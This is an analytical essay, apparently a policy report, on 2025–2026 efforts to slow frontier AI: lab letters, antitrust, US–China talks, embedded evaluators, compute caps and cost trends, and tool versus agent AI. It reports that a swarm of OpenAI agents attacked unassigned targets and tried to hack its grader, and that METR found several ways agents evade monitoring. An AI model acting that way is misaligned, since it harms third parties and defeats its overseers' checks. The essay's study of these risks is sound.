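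In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no government adopted the ban.

The failure of the 2023 letter is weak evidence that rivals cannot agree. In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that expects its rivals to race will race too, and the letter gave labs no reason to expect their rivals to hold back. It is more worrying that Anthropic dropped a promise it had written itself and gave competition as the reason.

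### Staff and executives ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Dario Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the option would exist later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who would slow down if they could trust their rivals would ask for this first, but so might people who wanted to look responsible without giving anything up.

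Amodei soon asked for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. There had also been an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

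1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

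Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would delay superintelligence without ruling it out, so it would make AI succession less likely only if people used the time well.

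Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Sam Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. Musk's agreement is harder to interpret, since he had backed a pause before and then founded a competitor.

Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, that assurance would not lead either company to slow down. If Martin has described their attitude correctly, they are in an assurance game, and they mainly lack a reason to trust each other.

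Financial pressure could change that. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. The more a company can earn by racing while its rival holds back, the closer their situation comes to a real prisoner's dilemma.

### Antitrust law and the government's refusal

Companies that trusted each other would still face a legal obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to hold back better products looks much like such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

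Safety may not be a good defence if AI companies are sued under antitrust law for agreeing to slow down. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. This strictness is sensible, because a cartel of AI companies could describe any delay that suited it as a safety measure.

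The government can remove the antitrust obstacle to an agreement among AI companies. Congress could pass an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the companies have not agreed among themselves, but it does not show that the United States is unable to slow them.

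The Trump administration has so far mostly declined to help AI companies coordinate a slowdown. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face incident and said the labs could slow down at any time. Each lab could do so separately, but the companies had asked for help in slowing down together.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. That department would also prosecute an illegal agreement between labs. In November, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific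 leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

This is good evidence that the United States will not join a binding limit soon, but weaker evidence about what will happen under later presidents or after a serious accident.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

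The first official talks between the United States and China on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Direct contact on AI safety then stopped for two years, until Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

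China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held the first session of that dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the talks are not necessarily about systems far beyond human ability. Bessent expected the two governments to share methods of testing models before release. They made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

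As of mid-November, neither the US nor China had explained publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that such warnings help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

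Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one result, an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the promised second exchange, since five days later Caixin still described that exchange as due in November.

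### Who would keep the lead

Chinese critics suspect that American interest in safety is partly an attempt to stay ahead. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators also claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race.

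American officials and executives have given them some grounds for suspicion. Amodei says one advantage of pacing is that companies could do the necessary safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and his government tightened its chip restrictions the same week.

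Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind an American one, and both then develop at half speed. The difference in capability stays the same, but the Chinese company now needs twelve months to reach the point where its rival is today. A speed limit therefore lengthens the lead in time, even though it applies equally to both companies. A ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, since the leader has to stop there while the other catches up. The United States would probably find a speed limit easier to accept, while China would probably prefer a ceiling.

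Amodei's plan may not ease that suspicion. He writes that its steps need not be taken strictly in order, but one of them is for democracies alone, and he expects agreement with authoritarian governments only as far as it proves possible. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay of his, objects that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance cannot be limited to one coalition. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

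Critics have accused AI companies of a similar motive at home, since costly safety rules can keep smaller competitors out of the market. A company may want to protect its lead and also sincerely fear its technology, so the danger could be real even if the accusation is true. But a rival that suspects the motive will be harder to persuade. The sacrifices companies have made are better evidence of their intentions than their written statements.

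### What the companies have done

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

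If OpenAI had believed it could never risk stopping, it would not have paused. But the second pause lasted only eleven days. OpenAI stopped because of a problem with its own systems, and it did not use the pause to bring rivals into a longer one. The pauses therefore show that fear of losing control can interrupt a race, but not that competitors can coordinate.

Anthropic carried out the first of Amodei's steps in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information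 and ask them to delay publication.

Outside access has already exposed a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the monitoring system. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and discovered that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

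Evaluators could make a later promise to slow down more believable, though they do not slow AI development themselves. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other was keeping an agreement without revealing technical secrets. This would require access that OpenAI's agreements may not allow, and the companies can end any arrangement that the law does not require.

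### Proposals for a common limit

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

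OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A perplexity of eight corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely next words, so a lower figure means better prediction.

Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of text, so a company could obey the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

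This exchange was a small step forward, since two fierce competitors were publicly discussing how to measure a limit that would apply to both. They had not agreed on the measure, where to set the limit, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

Signatories of broader declarations have committed to less. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight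 within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he has no power to make them do so.

Only legislation could bind American companies, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
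- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of these bills, the SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei asked for. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit do not have to agree on one among themselves. But it has only one Republican backer, and Trump could veto any of the bills, which would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

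### Restraint or empty promises

The steps taken in 2026 differ in who acted and in how far anybody is bound:

| Step | Kind | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | Unilateral | Stopped some work for up to two weeks |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unilateral, by two rivals | None directly |
| July staff letter | Joint request | None |
| Altman–Brockman proposal and Kaplan's reply | Unilateral offers to set a joint limit | None yet |
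| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Joint, without a commitment to slow down | None |
| Paris Call | Joint and voluntary | None |
| Three bills in Congress | Binding if enacted | None yet |

A pessimist can point out that the only measures that slowed AI at all were brief and unilateral. After almost four years of letters and pledges, no two developers have jointly held back a model. Anthropic gave up its strongest promise when competitors kept going, and the US government, which could organise a slowdown among American companies, has refused to. This record strongly supports the prediction that voluntary pledges will not stop a race.

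An optimist can reply that the participants' positions have changed a great deal. In 2023 critics were asking the leading labs to slow down, and in 2026 the heads of those labs were asking for a slowdown themselves. The labs have also begun preparing for an agreement by admitting evaluators and discussing how to measure a limit. The US and Chinese governments are at least talking again. If developers were bound to race whatever their rivals did, they would have little reason to take these steps except for appearances.

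Appearances may be part of the problem, and companies could do more to show that they are serious. For example, Anthropic could promise to delay its next model by six months if OpenAI, Google and xAI did the same and let METR confirm it. Anthropic would lose nothing if the others refused, and the public would learn which of them preferred to race. The companies' lawyers might object on antitrust grounds, but publicly asking for permission to make the offer would also be informative.

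The record supports a narrower claim than Sutton's. Competitors have not agreed to slow down without a government to organise it, and the two most important governments have not tried to negotiate a limit. Nobody has signed a binding agreement, so whether one would hold is untested.

Time may be the greater difficulty. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not start until 18 months after it became law, while Amodei's fear of a swarm that could take over the internet was about the next 6–12 months. If he is even roughly right about the pace of AI, governments that are able to agree could still do so too late.

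## Falling costs and how long restraint can last

Even an agreement reached in time might not last, because AI of any given ability keeps getting cheaper to build. The argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model with a given capability falls every year.
2. Today only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so governments have few developers to restrain.
3. If those companies stop, costs keep falling, until hundreds or thousands of groups can afford what the leaders gave up.
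4. No agreement can restrain that many groups forever.
5. Restraint can therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

According to this argument, even if today's leaders trusted each other, all stopped, and kept their word, somebody else would still build superintelligence later. The delay would depend on how fast costs fall and whether they would keep falling at the same rate after the leaders stopped.

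### Three falling costs

The first cost is that of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% range in its detailed estimate is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The longer trend was similar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

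Training efficiency has improved faster, but nobody knows exactly how fast. It rises when better algorithms or data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that it improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. An older, widely used estimate, which Ho helped to produce, was 2.8-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, and measures how quickly the minimum computing needed to match an existing capability falls. The estimates differ so much partly because companies seldom disclose how much computing they use, and because models soon score too high on a benchmark for it to show a long trend.

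The third cost is running a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms. Epoch AI had earlier measured falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

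These trends affect a limit on training in different ways:

| What improves | Recent estimate | Effect on a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold a year | Makes it cheaper to break the limit |
| Training efficiency | About 10-fold a year, perhaps 2 to 50 | Lets developers achieve more within the limit |
| Price of running a model of fixed quality | 5- to 10-fold a year | Lets more people use models that already exist |

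Gains in training efficiency and chips multiply, so if efficiency improves threefold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in 4.6 years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, this would take 2.6 years. Costs have fallen at a similar rate before for less impressive systems. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

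### How long a cap would hold

A cap on training runs counts operations, so cheaper chips do not weaken it as long as everyone obeys. Better training efficiency does. If a capability needs *N* operations today, the cap allows *C*, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, developers can reach the capability legally after

ln(*N*/*C*)/ln(*g*) years.

Take a capability that needs 10^27 operations and a cap of 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers then need a thousandfold gain in efficiency:

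| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 26 |
| 2-fold | 10 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

The 1.3-fold case assumes that governments restrict research as well as training. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.3-fold rate is about a quarter of the threefold rate. Scher guessed that a research ban would cut research effort by 90–99%, but progress would probably fall by less than that because many researchers now duplicate each other's work. So 1.3 is a reasonable illustration but not a forecast.

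The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, that everyone obeys the cap and that governments never change it. It also assumes that the capability has no minimum computing requirement above 10^24 operations. Nobody knows of such a minimum, and the human brain gives some reason to doubt that one exists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match what the brain does. At that rate, matching a person's first thirty years of learning, or about a billion seconds, would take about 10^24 operations. Evolution had shaped the brain before that learning began, so the comparison does not show that engineers could develop the capability with so few operations. Still, it would be rash to rely on a cap of 10^24 operations to prevent the capability forever.

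Recent models show how quickly developers can close such a gap. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on a general index of capability in August 2025, and its training used very roughly 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 and used about an eleventh as much computation for training.

But catching up is easier than going first. One method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. If a cap prevented anyone from training the stronger model, nobody could distil it. Estimates such as MIRI's sixtyfold a year measure how cheaply developers can repeat what others have done. They may therefore greatly overstate how fast a capability that nobody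 has yet reached would become affordable.

### Would efficiency keep improving under a cap?

Developers have made AI models more efficient while also using much more computing, about five times more each year for frontier models since 2020. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains depended on the growth in computing. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, and found that together the innovations made these models less than ten times more efficient.

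They then trained models of several sizes using two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, according to Ho's account of the results. Measured efficiency could therefore rise year after year without any new invention, because companies used an old one on a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which work better at larger scale.

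If most efficiency gains work this way, a cap on computing would also slow the progress that is supposed to make it ineffective. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers might not discover some improvements, because an algorithm that works very well in a huge model can look unremarkable in a small one.

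There are several reasons to be cautious about this finding. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, so applying their results to modern models requires a very long extrapolation. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning. Ho observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found such algorithms because their companies were scaling up, and that under a cap they would look for ones that work well below it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets still catch up in the long run, unless the progress shared across the field stops completely.

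A cap would also reduce funding for progress. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year, and investors pay for this because they expect companies to sell better models. If selling much better models became illegal, investors would spend less on researchers and new chips. But companies would still want cheaper ways to run the models they already had, and many chips designed for running models can also train them. Existing models could also do some of the research.

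Costs would probably keep falling after the leaders stopped, as step 3 of the argument from falling costs claims. But that step includes no reason to expect them to fall at today's rate, and restraint could last twenty years longer with a 1.3-fold gain than with a threefold one.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets everyone reach a higher one with the same money. If efficiency doubles, a start-up with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $20 million, while a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $2 billion. The start-up can then match last year's models, but the larger company is still ahead.

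As long as the leading developers continue, they will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, well before thousands of groups can afford it. For superintelligence, this makes them a more urgent problem than wider access. If they stop, wider access becomes the main concern, because other groups can then catch up.

Pilz and colleagues favour oversight of large computing clusters, but they think a joint pause is likely to work only while few developers have the capability in question. A longer pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and even then full control "may remain an elusive goal".

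Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, indicate how close the followers are. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days as of 3 December. The lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

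The lag in hacking ability matters most for security. It was 6–7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4–7 months for GLM-5.2, released in June, down from 6–10 months in its earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

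These short lags do not mean that thousands of groups can build frontier models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year, but the people who run such models could not have trained them. A small number of well-funded companies train the leading open-weight models and then give them away, so an agreement would have to bind those companies before they release their models.

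The lag is also weak evidence of what followers would do if they had nobody to follow. If the leaders stopped, a company four months behind might catch up within four months. To go further, it would have to do the expensive exploration that the leaders do now, without their models to learn from.

### Chip controls as a test

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives some evidence of whether governments can slow the spread of AI by controlling hardware. The controls have worked as far as hardware is concerned. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it made a hundred times more AI chips by 2027.

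Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to hold Huawei back for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and would still have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Huawei would therefore produce about a hundredth of Nvidia's computing power in 2028.

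Yet Chinese companies release most of the leading open-weight models, only months behind the American frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year while the United States kept far more total computing power. Efficiency gains help explain how both can be true. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power is only a year behind, and distillation can shorten the gap. Epoch AI adds that Chinese developers can train on weaker domestic chips when they cannot get Western ones, though it costs them more.

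Controls on hardware can therefore limit for years how much AI a country trains and runs, but they delay any particular capability for a much shorter time. They also depend on political decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

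This test is harder in one way than the one a treaty would face, because China never agreed to go without the chips. It is easier in another way, because the controls only have to keep China behind, while a ban on superintelligence would have to keep every country below a fixed level.

### Bostrom's two theses

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most general form of the idea that restraint only delays a technology. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is right, a ban on large training runs cannot prevent superintelligence forever while other research continues. For example, neuroscientists might discover how the brain learns from so little data and publish a method that needs no large training run.

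Like the tech tree argument, the conjecture gives no date, so it is hard to test, and it concerns discovery rather than use. It also explicitly does not apply if the effort ceases. To keep the effort stopped, the world might have to restrict more and more neighbouring fields, which would make a permanent ban far more burdensome than a temporary one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if one of those capabilities were both cheap and devastating. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has been black, his term for a technology that would destroy the civilisation that invented it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks civilisation might not have survived if physicists had discovered that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal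 and a battery.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

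Superintelligence that anyone could build and nobody could control would be a "black ball", Nick Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Some people want AI to replace humanity, but they have little influence while training costs billions of dollars. If the cost fell to that of a house, a handful of them would be enough to bring it about.

Under Bostrom's hypothesis, states could still stop individuals from using such a technology, but they might need to keep everyone under constant surveillance. He imagined people wearing cameras and microphones that software and officials monitor. He recognized that a government could easily abuse this system, and did not recommend setting it up now.

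### What delay can buy, and what it costs

Governments could lower a cap over time. In the example with threefold gains, they could keep it at 10^24 operations for six years and then cut it to a third of its level each year, so that the capability stayed just out of reach. But they would eventually have to police home computers as well as data centres. After another 6.3 years the cap would be 10^21 operations, which one H100 chip can perform in about eleven days. That chip cost about $26,000 in 2025. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, equally powerful hardware would by then cost less than $200.

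With gains of 1.3-fold a year, the cap would not need to fall that far for more than fifty years. Restricting research early therefore means enforcement can be less intrusive later, though the restriction is itself intrusive. Governments could also stop chip makers from producing ever cheaper AI hardware, but this would considerably hurt everyone who uses it for something else.

Nuclear technology shows that falling costs do not always lead to wide access. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older method used, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. Enrichment still needs specialised equipment that governments can track. Whether access to dangerous AI stays limited in the same way depends mostly on whether training it continues to need large numbers of specialised chips.

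Delay can also give defenders time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues stress the period between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others. In that time, governments can make DNA suppliers screen their orders, or have software companies repair weaknesses before attackers find them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. A drawback of pausing frontier development is that defenders lose the stronger models they would have used. They would still have an advantage in numbers, since large companies can run many more copies of a model than attackers can.

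Such defences would help much less against a superintelligence that escaped control, because it might get round them. Delay would help mainly by giving researchers time to learn how to control it. If that took fifteen years, the cap that fails after 6.3 years would end too soon, but the one that lasts 26 years would leave more than a decade to spare. The objection that no ban can last forever is therefore decisive only for someone who thinks that reliable control is impossible and that governments are unwilling to enforce the ban indefinitely.

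Finding a safe method would not end the need for enforcement. Careful developers would use it, but a careless one could still build an unsafe system, and doing so would get cheaper every year. Governments might then ask a safe superintelligence to find and stop unsafe systems. That could work, and it would spare people much of the inspection work. But a system with the authority to watch every computer in the world and shut down any of them would already hold much of the power that the ban was meant to keep in human hands.

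## Whether competition favours autonomous agents over tools

Even while restraint on building AI lasts, organisations must decide how to use the AI they can already buy. According to the market argument, organisations that hand more work and decisions to AI outperform the rest. This is easiest to test by looking only at work, before asking who ends up with power. A tool helps a person who decides and acts, while an agent carries out whole tasks and makes decisions itself. If people with good tools can keep up with agents, a firm loses nothing by keeping people in those roles, and the market argument fails at its first step.

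### Why agents might outcompete tools

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, used Google Maps as his example. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could work in this "tool mode" and be far safer than an agent.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools in any competitive market. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In high-frequency trading, a human overseer who causes half the delay would therefore limit a firm to twice its present speed.

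The time human approval takes matters more as AI improves. Suppose software takes nine minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the clerk saves a tenth of the time. If better software takes only six seconds, the clerk's minute is 91% of the total, and removing the clerk makes the process eleven times faster.

Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about scale. A cleaner with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They accept that AI helps workers in the short run, when it cannot yet do whole jobs, but they expect it to replace those workers in the long run. Their example leaves out the price of the robots. If a cleaner costs $15 a room and a better tool triples the cleaner's speed, a robot has to cost less than $5 a room to compete.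 Good tools can therefore postpone replacement, though not forever if robots keep getting cheaper.

In advanced chess, where people play with help from chess programs, the human role shrank within about a decade. Gwern describes how grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so no person has to judge what counts as a good result, whereas in many jobs that judgement is a large part of the work.

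Gwern also argues that acting makes AI more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to study, try things and learn from the results. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

That last argument is sound about ability but leaves out risk, since a buyer has to trust the agent to hold back when it should. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes when faulty software placed unintended orders. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop agents' adoption, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

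AI companies have largely built agents, as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies do this because it makes business sense and their users want it. It adds that developers could not keep AI tool-like just by wanting to, because systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents.

### The case for services and tools

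Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, denies that competition requires a general agent with open-ended goals. He argues that people value AI for services such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every ability. Developers could therefore meet all demand with many systems for bounded tasks, including systems that develop new services. Drexler accepts that some of these systems would be agents and that together they could automate nearly all work, so he disagrees with Gwern less than he first seems to.

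They differ mainly over which decisions people would keep. Drexler expects competition to lead people to automate fast, tactical decisions, as in missile guidance and trading. But long-term plans seldom require a decision within seconds, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options. A person can choose among them without falling behind.

Advanced chess suggests a problem with Drexler's argument. If the AI's first choice is usually the best, a person who picks a different one usually does worse. The argument works better where there is no agreed measure of success. For example, whether a hospital should spend more on cancer or on maternity care depends partly on what its patients and funders want. An AI could predict their answer but would have no way to be right independently of them.

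Developers have since built a few general models instead of the many specialised systems Drexler described. But they sell these models mostly for bounded tasks, such as repairing a program, which is closer to what he described than to an agent that sets its own goals.

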